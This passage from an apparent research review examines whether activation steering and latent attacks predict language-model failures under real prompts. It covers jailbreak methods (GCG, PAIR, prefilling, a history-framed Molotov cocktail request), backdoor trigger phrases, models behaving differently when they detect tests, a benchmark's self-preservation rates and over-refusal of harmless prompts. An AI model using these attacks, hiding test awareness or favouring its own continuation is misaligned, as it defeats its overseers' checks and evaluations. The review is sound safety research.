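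They take this as a sign that the bias is genuine and that evaluation awareness was not distorting their measurements. Nemotron may have had almost no awareness to suppress, since only 0.8% of its outputs contained phrases about being tested. Strengthening the awareness raised that figure to 5.2% and lowered the bias, as expected if a model behaves more carefully when it notices a test.

The pushes could also have lowered the rates by disrupting the model generally. A model answering at random would keep the current system half the time in the first role and replace it half the time in the second, for a self-preservation rate of 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. Pushes in opposite directions both brought Qwen close to 25%. Even without a push, its rate varied by about 15 percentage points between runs. In a separate test, storing the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with much less precision cut its rate from 66% to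 42%, so damage to a model can look like an improvement on this benchmark. The steering results include no random controls.

### What else the vector may carry

Suppose a supposed test-awareness vector v is a mixture of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for recognizing tests (t) and one for ethical caution (e):

v = 0.8t + 0.6e

A push of length 10 against v moves the activation by 8 against t and by 6 against e. The model may then misbehave because the push directly reduced its caution, whether or not it still recognizes the test. Anthropic raises this possibility for its Sonnet 4.5 results. It considers this less likely because neither its prompt pairs nor its feature labels refer to good or bad behavior, but it cannot rule it out.

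Random controls do little to show whether v is a mixture, because a random push is almost perpendicular to e and would barely change the model's caution either way. To test for a mixture, the evaluator needs vectors for the specific concepts that might be mixed in.

Pushing against "fake or suspicious content" might make a model more gullible in general, and an assistant that doubts fake invoices and implausible instructions is safer in ordinary use too. Greater gullibility would fit the audits of Sonnet 4.5, where the model mostly became more willing to go along with others. Several of Anthropic's vectors also concern fantasy or imagination, and may affect how seriously a model treats the people in a scenario. The 16-pair vector contrasts a real user with an AI evaluator, so it could represent who the model is talking to as well as whether it is being tested.

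In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that models' reactions to tests may come from sycophancy, the tendency to give people what they seem to want. They told GPT-OSS-20B to use type hints if it suspected an evaluation, then gave it programming tasks alongside text written in the style of either a researcher or an ordinary user. Strengthening features related to sycophancy improved the model's ability to tell the two styles apart about as much as strengthening features related to scheming did. In a separate experiment, they trained four models to be more sycophantic. Three became significantly better at telling the styles apart, and the effect was weaker in the fourth.

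Baek and colleagues do not rule out scheming. They chose the features using only five prompts per category, so the sycophancy and scheming features may be mixtures. If their explanation is right and a model misbehaves in tests because it senses that researchers hope for a dramatic result, suppressing its awareness of being tested should make it behave better. Sonnet 4.5 behaved worse, which is more consistent with a model that tries to look good, or is simply more careful, when it recognizes a test.

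An evaluator could separate these explanations by comparing the test-awareness vector with vectors of the same length for suspicion, fiction and sycophancy. If e is known, the evaluator can also subtract e's share from v, leaving 0.8t, and repeat the test. The evaluator could also apply the original push to real sessions that contain no signs of a test. If the push increases the model's willingness to break rules by the same amount there, it is probably affecting something other than evaluation awareness.

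### Models that notice or counteract the push

Injecting a vector may reveal to the model that it is being tested, because nobody does this in normal use. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added vectors for particular concepts to a model's activations and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time. The model was asked directly, so the result does not show that a model would notice an injected vector unprompted during a safety test.

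A model can counteract a push to its activations without noticing it. Later layers can undo a change made earlier, as in the models that Jiang and colleagues trained to turn a harmful internal state back into a refusal. The model also keeps reading the prompt, and each new sign that it is being tested can restore some of the awareness that the push removed. This may be why the § symbol still appeared on 90.6% of exam questions in Donnelly and colleagues' experiment.

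Both possibilities make good behavior under suppression harder to interpret, since the model may have recovered its awareness or gained a new reason to suspect a test. Evaluators can look for signs of this by searching the model's reasoning for remarks about strange thoughts or interference, and by asking it afterward whether anything seemed unusual. They can also compare the results with those for an unrelated vector that the model notices equally often. If that vector also makes the model more cautious, the caution may be a reaction to the injection.

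## Does weakness to internal perturbation predict failure under real prompts?

Users of a closed model can only send it prompts, so an internal stress test of such a model is useful mainly if it helps predict failures under prompts that testers did not try. This only requires that models that break easily under internal attacks also tend to break easily under prompt attacks. That link can hold even though prompts can almost never recreate the perturbed activations, as *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* proves. Researchers have looked for the link by comparing many models, and by training models against internal attacks to see whether they then resist prompt attacks better.

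The linear example, with a starting score of 3 and a weight vector of length 0.5, shows why weakness to internal perturbation could predict failure under real prompts and why it might not. Suppose a jailbreak prompt moves the activation by a length of 20. If 40% of that length points against the weight vector, the score falls by 20 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 4, to −1, and the model complies. If only 10% does, the score falls by 1, to 2, and the model still refuses. Two models with the same distance to failure could therefore differ greatly in how often prompts make them fail, depending on the direction in which prompts tend to move their activations.

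### Sixty-five models with suppressed knowledge

Che and colleagues ran the largest comparison. They used eight "unlearning" methods to suppress hazardous biology knowledge in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, saved eight checkpoints from each, and added one published model, making 65 versions. The original model scored 70% on a multiple-choice biology test. The best checkpoint from each method scored between 24% and 32%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

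The researchers then attacked every version in 11 ways and measured how much of the lost accuracy came back:

- Five attacks changed the prompt. GCG and AutoPrompt used gradients to choose tokens, BEAST searched for additions that the model found probable, PAIR had another language model write them, and the researchers wrote the fifth by hand.
- Two attacks changed activations. Each added an optimized perturbation to the activations for a fixed introductory sentence, one at the embedding layer and one at layer 5.
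- Four attacks changed the weights. One removed 15% of them, one fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia text, and two fine-tuned it on biology papers.

The table shows accuracy for five of the best checkpoints. "Tampering" covers the six attacks on activations or weights.

| Unlearning method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
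| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Prompt attacks recovered almost none of the knowledge from the model trained with representation rerouting, but tampering recovered most of it. That model was harder to break with prompts than the RMU model but easier to break by tampering, so models do not always rank the same under the two kinds of attack.

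Over all 65 versions, though, the results of different attacks were closely related. Three components, each a weighted combination of the 11 attacks, explained 89% of the variation in how much accuracy the attacks recovered, far fewer than would have been needed if every attack had exploited a separate weakness. Both activation attacks tended to recover more accuracy from the versions that were more vulnerable to the best prompt attack.

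Results from one prompt attack still predicted results from another better than tampering results did. Correlations between prompt attacks ranged from 0.78 to 0.97, while correlations between tampering and prompt attacks varied more and were generally weaker.

Most of the 65 versions come in groups of eight checkpoints, each group from a single training run, so they are also not independent pieces of evidence. An early checkpoint has forgotten little, so no attack can recover much from it. This alone could make the attacks' results correlate somewhat, even if the attacks exploited different weaknesses. Che and colleagues reduced the problem by giving more weight to versions that had unlearned more successfully, and they treat their significance tests only as a rough guide.

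### How much internal attacks add to a prediction

Evaluators can already run prompt attacks, so the question is whether tampering attacks add information. Che and colleagues tried to predict each model version's worst result under any prompt attack from its results under a few other attacks. They fitted each prediction on all but one unlearning method and tested it on the one left out.

When the researchers used four attacks as predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual results rose from 0.77 to 0.83 if the four included tampering attacks. The share of variation explained, which is the square of the correlation, rose from about 59% to 69%. The researchers think the benefit might be larger for an unfamiliar kind of attack. Their two strongest prompt attacks, GCG and AutoPrompt, work in similar ways, so each predicted the other well, and a new kind of attack might have less in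 common with both. Tampering attacks did not consistently improve predictions of the average prompt attack, as opposed to the worst one.

It is unclear how much of the gain came from perturbing activations. Of the five most accurate combinations of three attacks, four included some form of fine-tuning, two included the embedding attack and none included the layer-5 attack.

Activation attacks take less compute than GCG. Each took 600 forward and 600 backward passes through the model, while GCG took between 5,120 and 25,600 forward passes. An evaluator could use activation attacks to decide which models to test with a longer prompt search.

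### A correlation does not give an upper limit

The study's most reassuring result for evaluators concerns fine-tuning attacks. On 64 of the 65 versions, the stronger of the two biology fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack, so an evaluator could use fine-tuning as a cautious estimate of what prompts might achieve. Che and colleagues make no such claim for activation attacks.

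An attack can correlate perfectly with prompt attacks and still underestimate them. If prompts always recovered twice as much knowledge as a latent attack, the latent attack would rank every model correctly, but a developer who treated its result as the worst case would miss half the knowledge that prompts could recover. On the original Llama, even the best of the six tampering attacks reached only 71% accuracy, while the best prompt attack reached 75%.

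The researchers also used a prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute that the models' defenders could not see. Fine-tuning did at least as well as this attack on 60 of the 65 versions. Correlations with this attack were weaker than with the standard prompt attacks, and the clearest remaining ones came from removing weights and fine-tuning on Wikipedia, not from perturbing activations.

Changing the questions weakened the link further. Scores on the Institute's own test of hazardous biology had a correlation of 0.64 with scores on the original questions. After adjusting for this correlation, Che and colleagues found that most tampering attacks on the original questions only weakly predicted results on the Institute's test. Both tests covered biology and used the same models, so this result is a reason to be cautious about using a stress test of one behavior to predict another.

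### Refusal

The same study compared nine versions of Llama that differed in their training against harmful requests. It found no clear correlation between a model's vulnerability to internal tampering and its vulnerability to standard prompt attacks. With nine models, a correlation must exceed about 0.67 to be statistically distinguishable from zero. If the true correlation were 0.5, the measured one would exceed that threshold only about a quarter of the time, so the result is compatible with a moderate link or none. One of the nine was an uncensored model, which could strongly affect any pattern in a group this small.

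The success of tampering attacks did correlate well with the success of Cascade, a commercial attack that works over several turns of conversation. This is encouraging because Cascade resembles what a determined human attacker might do, but the correlation was measured on the same nine models.

Jiang and colleagues offer a more controlled comparison, because their dissociated Llama model differs from the original only in the training that gave it a hidden internal weakness. They ran GCG on both models with 25 harmful requests that they had not used to build or select the dissociated model. The attack had 500 steps to find a 20-token addition to each request.

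| Llama 3.2 3B | Original | Dissociated |
|---|---|---|
| Requests where GCG reached its target opening | 22 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Median steps to reach it | 166 | 21 |
| Requests with a harmful answer | 16% | 52% |

The 52% and 16% correspond to 13 and 4 requests. A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance, so in this case the model that was more vulnerable to internal perturbation was also more vulnerable to real prompts.

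The gap between the models was much smaller under prompts than under the latent attack, which succeeded on 86% of requests for the dissociated model and 9% for the original. The experiment also covers only one pair of models. Training pulled the dissociated model's ordinary activations toward those of an openly harmful model, which could have made prompt attacks easier in ways that a naturally occurring weakness would not. Jiang and colleagues do not claim that prompts alone can exploit the weakness.

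A combined attack by Gu and colleagues provides little evidence on whether weakness to internal perturbation predicts failure under real prompts. They applied random noise to the activations before running a short GCG search, and counted a prompt as broken if the combination worked at any layer. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, success rose from 14% with GCG alone to 93% with both. But noise alone had already succeeded on 92% of prompts in their main experiment. Although the two tests may not have used identical settings, most of the improvement could come from the noise.

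Models can also pass internal tests and still fail, as Thapliyal's detector did when he replaced tokens. Llama-3-8B-RR complied with nothing in the audit by Jiang and colleagues, but it was one of nine models studied by Che and colleagues, who report that they could break every safety-trained model in the group, most effectively with fine-tuning and Cascade.

### Latent adversarial training

If internal weakness contributes to failures under prompts, removing the weakness should make prompt attacks less successful. Latent adversarial training (LAT) tests this. Let f be the part of the model below the chosen layer, g the part above it, and θ the model's weights. For each training prompt xᵢ with a desired answer yᵢ, the developer solves

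min over θ of Σ max over δᵢ of L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ), subject to ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

The inner part searches for the perturbation δᵢ that makes the desired answer least likely. The outer part adjusts the weights to make that answer likely again despite the perturbation. The developer alternates between the two, so each round of training uses perturbations found for the current model.

In 2024, Casper and colleagues used latent adversarial training (LAT) to protect against failures the developer has not identified, rather than against attackers who can edit activations. To simulate unknown failures, they trained hidden triggers into models, then trained the models further on data without the triggers. They compared LAT with training against perturbed inputs and with training under random latent perturbations.

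LAT worked best on an image classifier. Each method's score combined accuracy on ordinary images with robustness to 18 kinds of attack not seen in training. LAT's improvement on this score was 68% larger than the improvement from training on perturbed inputs. It was also 68% larger for removing triggers made of small image patches, but only 1.5% larger for triggers made of natural features. On a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries in text, LAT's advantage was about 1%, both for attacks written by people and for hidden triggers. With Llama-2-7B-chat, some settings of both LAT and ordinary adversarial training made the model respond more strongly to its trigger.

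Sheshadri and colleagues got stronger results in language models with targeted attacks, which search for internal perturbations that push the model toward a specific harmful answer. They attacked Llama-3-8B-instruct at four layers while training it to refuse, then tested it with prompt attacks not used in training. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the start of the model's answer, and in a many-shot attack, the attacker fills the prompt with examples of compliance.

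| Prompt attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |

The last column combines attacks on the embedding layer with attacks on deeper layers, so it does not isolate the effect of the deeper ones. In a separate experiment with Llama 2, refusal training with embedding attacks alone cut PAIR's success rate from 17.7% to 3.0% and GCG's from 16.8% to 1.9%, which suggests that the embedding attacks may account for much of the improvement. Adding deeper attacks improved average robustness further, although there was little room left for improvement.

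Simple prompts written by people could also fool the trained models. The researchers got around one model's safeguards by claiming to study twentieth-century history, asking about the history of Molotov cocktails, and then asking how to make one.

### Backdoors

The most direct evidence that internal attacks can reach failures that prompt testing misses comes from the same researchers' work on backdoors. They took five models that other researchers had trained to behave harmfully when a secret phrase appeared in the prompt. They then tried to remove this behavior without using the phrase, either with ordinary preference training, which rewards harmless answers over harmful ones, or with the same training under latent attacks. A separate model scored the answers, with higher scores for safer ones. Results for three of the five models were as follows:

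| Secret phrase | Before, with phrase | Preference training, with phrase | LAT, with phrase | LAT, without phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

Preference training alone left every score below zero. LAT raised the scores substantially, but the phrases still lowered them afterward, especially ILoveAppleJuice. Testers would have been very unlikely to guess these phrases, so this case is close to Christiano's RSA-2048 example.

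The developer also needed a rough idea of the hidden behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues trained on general examples of harmful text, without using the trigger phrases or the models' own harmful answers. Attacks built from such examples might not activate a backdoor that made a model lie about one company's finances.

LAT gave mixed results for suppressing knowledge. Sheshadri and colleagues found that it slowed relearning. Repeated training on two examples recovered an average of 75% of the lost performance without LAT and 60% with it. But in the comparison by Che and colleagues, adding LAT to RMU made no useful difference. The best prompt attack raised accuracy by 8 percentage points without LAT and 7 with it, and the best tampering attack raised it by 31 points without LAT and 32 with it.

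### Training on personality statements

If LAT only helped with the kinds of harm in its training data, its success would be weak evidence about dispositions in general. Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Personality Alignment*, replaced the harmful requests in the training data with 66 short statements from psychological questionnaires and similar sources. They trained the model to agree with 45 statements expressing traits such as conscientiousness and disagree with 21 expressing traits such as malice or sycophancy, while a latent attack pushed it toward the opposite answers.

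This training made Llama 3 much harder to break with prompts. GCG's success rate fell from 27% to 0% and PAIR's from 25% to 3%. TAP, which like PAIR uses a language model to rewrite the prompt, fell from 26% to 6%. When the researchers reversed the desired answers, TAP's success rate rose to 38%, so the content of the statements mattered as well as the training procedure. Llama 2 improved much less, with GCG's success rate falling from 40% to 34%.

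However, the trained Llama 3 also refused 97.3% of harmless prompts written to sound dangerous, and the model trained with standard LAT refused 99.6%. A model that refuses nearly everything that sounds dangerous will do well against jailbreaks even if it is no better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

A follow-up study partly answers this objection. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B mainly to disagree with undesirable statements such as "I insult people". They attacked the embedding layer and four deeper layers, with an ℓ2 budget of 6. Afterwards, direct harmful requests and five kinds of prompt attack almost never succeeded. They ran GCG and AutoPrompt directly on the trained model, so these attacks could adapt to the defense. Refusals of the harmless but suspicious-sounding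 prompts rose from 53% before training to 66% after it, compared with 99% after standard LAT. This increase is too small to explain the whole improvement, though the original model already refused more than half of these prompts.

These results show that training against internal attacks can improve resistance to unfamiliar prompts, but not that an internal stress test would have identified the weak models in advance. To test that, researchers would also have to measure each model's gain in internal robustness and check whether the models with the largest gains also improved most under prompts. Gu and colleagues point out that work on LAT has mostly tested behavior without measuring internal robustness.

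### Better training, same internal weakness

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) did test a LAT model internally, in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, and found an unexpected weakness. They compared three versions of Llama 2 7B: the original chat model, one trained against attacks on its embeddings, and one trained against attacks at layer 4. They used the method of Arditi and colleagues to remove each version's own refusal direction, then sent it 520 harmful requests.

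The original model still refused 20.4% of the requests, the embedding-trained version 38.1%, and the LAT version 16.9%. The difference between the original and the LAT version could be chance, but LAT clearly did not protect the model against this intervention, while embedding training helped.

The researchers think LAT made refusal more concentrated. Two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation in activation differences between harmful and harmless instructions in the LAT version, compared with 54% in the original. A more concentrated representation is easier to remove with a single vector. The LAT version resisted removal of the original model's refusal direction better than removal of its own, so an auditor who reused a vector from an earlier model would have overestimated the LAT version's robustness.

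The study shows that training against one kind of internal perturbation can leave a model just as vulnerable to another, so "internal robustness" is not a single property. It doesn't prove that a model can be robust to prompts but vulnerable to internal perturbations, because it did not test these versions with jailbreak prompts, and removing a direction completely is a much larger intervention than the attacks used in LAT.

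### When the test becomes a training target

Any link between internal tests and prompt failures may weaken once developers train models to pass the tests. Only one of the eight unlearning methods that Che and colleagues compared used latent attacks in training, so their correlations mostly describe models trained without such attacks.

Their TAR models, which are trained to withstand fine-tuning, illustrate the danger with a different test. Only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raised the chosen TAR model's accuracy by more than 10 points, but the model was of little use as a chatbot. Its score for conversation quality was 0.12 out of 1, compared with 0.78 for the original Llama.

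A model might also become robust where the evaluator tests and stay weak elsewhere. When Gu and colleagues trained models to keep refusing under noise, the attack became less successful at many layers, including ones they had not trained. They still worry about "whack-a-mole", in which each repair is followed by a weakness at another layer. They saw such a shift in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, but it may only reflect a change of prompts.

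The evidence is mixed on whether training moves a model's weaknesses to different layers. In the study by Abbas and colleagues, removing the refusal direction from layer 14 worked best in all three versions of Llama 2, including the one trained against latent attacks. The two studies used different models and interventions, so both may be right. Either way, an evaluator cannot assume that the same layer will matter before and after training.

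Evaluators can make the test harder to train against by keeping some of it secret. They could withhold which layers, target answers and kinds of perturbation they plan to use, and recompute any steering vectors from the finished model. They could also reserve a set of prompt attacks and periodically check whether the internal results still predict failures under those attacks.

### From knowledge and refusal to honesty

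The correlations are strongest for suppressed knowledge, where there is reason to expect a closer link than for honesty. When an attack makes a model answer biology questions correctly, it shows that the knowledge is still stored in the weights. Other attacks can target the same knowledge, so it makes sense that their success rates rise and fall together. But any capable model can already write a false sentence, so a successful attack on honesty shows only that one particular perturbation was enough to change the model's behavior. A pressure prompt might change it through some other mechanism.

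Refusal is a closer comparison because it is also a disposition. The evidence consists of nine models with no clear correlation, one pair of models with a deliberate weakness, and training studies that mostly didn't measure internal robustness. The personality studies come closest to honesty because some of their training statements concerned sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Le and colleagues found that Llama 3's score rose from 52.4% to 57.4% on one version of TruthfulQA and from 37.0% to 38.1% on another. A higher score could reflect better knowledge or more caution instead of less willingness to lie.

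A direct test would need many models with different honesty training. For each model, an evaluator would measure the smallest perturbation that makes it contradict its own beliefs, then separately count how often it lies under pressure prompts like those in the MASK benchmark. An 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 would require about 29 models. These would have to come from separate training runs, since checkpoints from one run are too alike. The evaluator would also have to check that the perturbation results predict lying under pressure better than each model's rate of lying under ordinary prompts does.

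## Can any prompt produce the internal states that perturbations create?

A prompt could reproduce a failure found by perturbation in three different senses:

- Same state: a prompt produces exactly the perturbed activations.
- Nearby state: a prompt produces activations within some stated distance of them.
- Same behavior: a prompt makes the model give the same kind of answer, whatever its activations are.

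*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, by Aayush Mishra, Daniel Khashabi and Anqi Liu of Johns Hopkins University, proves that steering almost never leads to a state that a prompt can produce. The function from prompts to activations is not surjective, meaning that it does not reach every point in its target space. The proof concerns only exact matches, not similar states.

### The theorem

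The proof assumes that the evaluator adds the vector at every token position. It covers both random vectors and difference-of-means vectors, even though the evaluator computes the latter from the model's own activations. An adversary could make one prompt's perturbed activations match another prompt's activations at one position by choosing a vector equal to the difference between them there, but the activations would almost surely differ at the next position.

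The argument compares one steered prompt, s, with one ordinary prompt, s′. Let Θ stand for the model's weights, and let g be the squared distance between the two activations:

g(Θ) = ‖(steered activation for s) − (ordinary activation for s′)‖²

The activations match only if g is zero. The model's calculations are smooth enough to make g a real-analytic function of the weights, meaning that around any point it equals an infinite polynomial. Such a function is zero either everywhere or only on a set with no volume, just as a curve drawn on paper has no area. One setting of the weights where g is not zero, however artificial, therefore rules out the first case. Mishra and colleagues construct such settings by hand, for example by making the activations depend only on token position. Randomly chosen weights then have zero probability of producing a match for that pair of prompts. Because there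 are only countably many pairs, and a countable sum of zeros is zero, the probability of a match for any pair at all is also zero.

The theorem assumes that developers start from random weights and train for a finite number of steps. It also assumes that the activation functions are smooth and that the steering vector is computed from reasonably varied prompts. It treats activations as exact real numbers, but computers round them, so a prompt could in principle reproduce steered activations exactly. The researchers leave this case to future work, though a Llama model with heavily rounded weights gave similar results in their experiments.

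### Exact equality is a demanding standard

The theorem sets no minimum distance between a steered activation and the nearest activation that a prompt can produce. For example, if someone marks every multiple of 0.001 from 0 to 1, a point picked uniformly at random from that range has zero probability of landing exactly on a mark, but it is always within 0.0005 of one.

Ordinary prompts also fail this standard when compared with each other. The theorem builds on an earlier proof that two different prompts almost never produce identical activations. Adding a comma to a request therefore produces a state that the original request cannot, although the model will usually answer both the same way.

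There are too few short prompts for their activations to come close to most points in a ball of activation space. In a space with 3,072 dimensions, covering a ball with smaller balls of half its radius takes at least 2^3,072 of them, or about 10^925. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows only about 10^255 prompts of 50 tokens, so nearly every point in the ball is more than half a radius away from anything these prompts produce. Above about 180 tokens, there are enough prompts that this argument no longer applies, though their activations may not spread out evenly enough to cover the ball. Steered activations are also not random points in the ball, since steering vectors usually come from differences between real prompts. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how close prompts can get to them.

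### Looking for the missing prompt

Mishra and colleagues steered three chat models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. They used one vector to suppress refusal and another to bring out an "evil" persona, with ten test prompts for each.

The first test used an algorithm called SipIt to work backwards from activations to a prompt. It tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one whose activation matches, and moves on to the next position. For a ten-token prompt and a vocabulary of 128,000, this takes at most 1.28 million checks, compared with about 10^51 for trying every prompt. SipIt recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token for every model and prompt.

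That failure is weak evidence about longer prompts. An activation at the first position depends only on the first token, so the search compared it with only one possible state per vocabulary entry. Later positions have many more possible states because each state also depends on the preceding tokens. SipIt also assumes that the matching prompt is as long as the original.

The researchers then had the search take the nearest token and continue whenever none matched. This usually reconstructed the original prompt, sometimes with small errors, and the model responded to the reconstruction as it would without steering. Stronger steering did not bring the activations closer to those of other prompts. Mishra and colleagues conclude that steering shifts activations in an unnatural way that other prompts can't reproduce.

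Geometry could also explain this result. Suppose the steering vector has length 3, and another prompt's activation is 4 away from the original in a perpendicular direction. The steered activation is then 3 away from the original and √(3² + 4²) = 5 away from the other prompt. The original stays nearest however strong the steering is. The experiment also shows that distance can be a poor guide to behavior, because the model refused the nearest prompt but complied when steered.

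A third experiment put 1 to 64 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers before the test request. With 32 or 64 examples, Llama often stopped refusing. But its activations were closest to the steered ones with no examples, and moved further away as examples were added. In the Qwen and Gemma models, the distance rose only slightly.

The researchers counted a response as a success if it contained no refusal phrases, which can overstate compliance. With 64 examples, Llama answered a request for a hacking program by describing a program to promote a secure network. Still, the experiment suggests that a prompt can get past refusals without bringing the model near the steered state. Even when the prompt included a steered answer and Llama copied it word for word as instructed, its activations did not match the steered ones.

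### Does the theorem rule out a prompt vulnerability?

Mishra and colleagues correctly conclude that successful steering does not imply that a prompt could cause the same failure. But their claim that steered behavior "is not exhibited by any real prompt" does not follow if behavior means what the model writes. In the linear example from earlier sections, the model complies whenever its score is below zero. The activations that lead to compliance fill half of the latent space, and a steered activation with a score of −1 is only one point in that half. A prompt could cause compliance by producing any activation there.

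The researchers leave open how close prompts can come to steered states. Their strongest reply to the objection that prompts might come close is that the measured distances were large and that steering and prompts seemed to work through different mechanisms. If so, a failure under steering might involve a part of latent space that prompts never approach. They also found that making models begin their answers with "Here" got past refusals about as often as steering did in most of the models tested. This never worked on a Llama model with latent adversarial training, although steering still got past its refusals on 91% of requests.

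Other work supports parts of this reply. Shih and colleagues found that some effective steering vectors are far longer than the natural changes they are meant to imitate. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that, on questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, moving activations along a curve fitted to ordinary activations gave more natural outputs than moving them in a straight line. Jailbreak suffixes that work on many requests also use a different mechanism from adding a fixed vector. According to *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025), they dominate the model's attention at the last few tokens before its answer, which reduces the influence of the request itself.

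### How different states can lead to the same behavior

Two distant activations can still have similar effects if later layers bring them closer together. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) looked for this by moving activations around a circle, which kept their length constant, and measuring how far apart neighboring points were several layers later. Around activations from real text, they found regions they call basins, where the layers compressed differences, separated by barriers where the layers stretched differences.

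In Llama 3 8B Instruct, activations from a refusal and from a compliant answer fell into separate basins along the refusal direction. The researchers asked the model why the sky is blue and moved the activation at the first token of its answer into the refusal basin. The model refused, and its activations at later tokens also tended to fall into that basin, even though the researchers had not changed them directly. This single perturbation led the model into a state much like the one it enters during an ordinary refusal.

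This demonstration used only a few requests and tested only pushes toward refusal. The team tested the idea more thoroughly on output language. When they chose the strength of each push so that it would land in the lowest part of the neighboring basin, Llama 3.1 8B continued English web text with a Chinese token 78% of the time, compared with 75% at the best fixed strength. Even with basins, natural and artificial states are not interchangeable. At the layers where the difference was clearest, Finlayson and colleagues could almost perfectly distinguish real activations from artificial ones with the same overall statistics by measuring how much the vectors grew as they passed through the model.

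Prompts can also have effects that resemble steering. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, gave six models the same texts or images with different questions, such as what topic a text is about and what emotion it expresses. They looked for a single rule to convert the activations under one question into those under the other. Adding a fixed vector, or rotating and rescaling the activations, explained much of the change. When the researchers put the converted activations back into the model, its answers shifted toward answering the new question. Reproducing most of the activations' new structure required a more flexible linear rule.

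Cheng and Kriegeskorte suggest that steering may work partly because it approximates what prompts do. Their questions concerned content such as emotion, style and number, so the result may not extend to refusal or honesty.

### Suffixes that imitate a steering vector

An evaluator can look for nearby states more directly by searching for text that produces activations similar to the steered ones. Akar (2026) did this in an ETH Zürich bachelor's thesis, *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, by searching for a short suffix to add to a request. The goal is to match the steered activations at four layers, but only at the formatting tokens between the request and the answer.

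Akar tested one vector that makes a model answer in German and another that suppresses refusal. The table shows results for suffixes that Akar optimized separately for each prompt, with the vector's results on Gemma for comparison.

| | Gemma 2 2B, vector | Gemma 2 2B, suffix | Qwen3 1.7B, suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered in German | 90% | 87% | 97% |
| Gave a harmful answer, strict judge | 50% | 27% | 41% |
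| Avoided refusal phrases | 82% | 91% | 91% |

The German suffixes worked about as well as the vector, which shows that text can imitate the relevant effect of a steering vector. The result doesn't reveal a new vulnerability, since a user can ask for an answer in German.

The results for refusal are harder to interpret. The suffixes made Gemma avoid refusal phrases slightly more often than the vector did, but produced fewer harmful answers. Under the strict judge, Gemma gave harmful answers to 6 of 22 requests with the suffixes and 11 with the vector, a difference that could be chance. Without any intervention, the four models Akar tested gave harmful answers to about 5% to 14% of requests.

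Closely matching the target internal state did not guarantee the same behavior. The search reduced the distance to its target by similar amounts for German and refusal, but the suffixes were much more successful for German. On Gemma, a single suffix optimized for all 22 harmful requests did better than suffixes optimized for each request separately, producing harmful answers to 45% of those requests and 32% of 22 new ones.

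Akar then reversed the process by averaging the activation changes that the German suffixes caused in Gemma and using the average as a steering vector. This vector produced German answers to 80% of the prompts, so the suffixes had moved the activations in a shared direction that was enough on its own to change the language.

This does not contradict the theorem, because the suffixes only approximated the steered activations, at a few positions and layers. But it does weaken the reply that prompts cannot come close enough to matter. The searches by Mishra and colleagues kept the prompt's length fixed, used ready-made examples or tried to reproduce the steered wording. Akar tested the reply more directly by searching for added text that matched the steered activations.

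### What successful suffixes have in common

Suffixes not designed to imitate a steering vector can also move activations in a similar direction. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) generated 10,000 suffixes for each of four chat models, using 100 harmful requests with 100 suffixes per request. They then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, giving 990,000 combinations per model.

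For each combination, they measured how far the suffix pushed the activation away from the refusal direction and how far it moved the activation perpendicular to that direction. In all four models, a larger push away from refusal predicted success. With the other measurements at their averages, increasing the push by one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 3 in Llama 3.2 1B and by 21 to 37 in the other models. Perpendicular movement had a smaller effect, which was positive in two models and negative in the other two.

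Prompts and steering can therefore both push activations away from refusal, even if the resulting activations are far apart in other directions. The evidence is mostly correlational, but Ball and colleagues also changed the search on Llama 3.2 to favor suffixes with a larger push. At the best of six settings, the share of successful combinations rose from 1.4% to 2.1%. The gain is small in absolute terms, and stronger settings reduced success.

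### Steering and examples as changes in belief

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer a theory of why prompts and steering can have similar effects. They treat a model as if it held a degree of belief in a concept, such as "I should answer as a narcissist would". Steering changes the model's prior, its belief before it sees any evidence, and examples in the prompt then add evidence. In simplified notation, the log-odds of an answer that fits the concept are

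b + sα + cNᵏ

Here b reflects the model's initial tendency, α is the steering strength and N is the number of examples. The constants s and c set the effects of steering and examples, and k is between 0 and 1, so each new example adds less than the one before.

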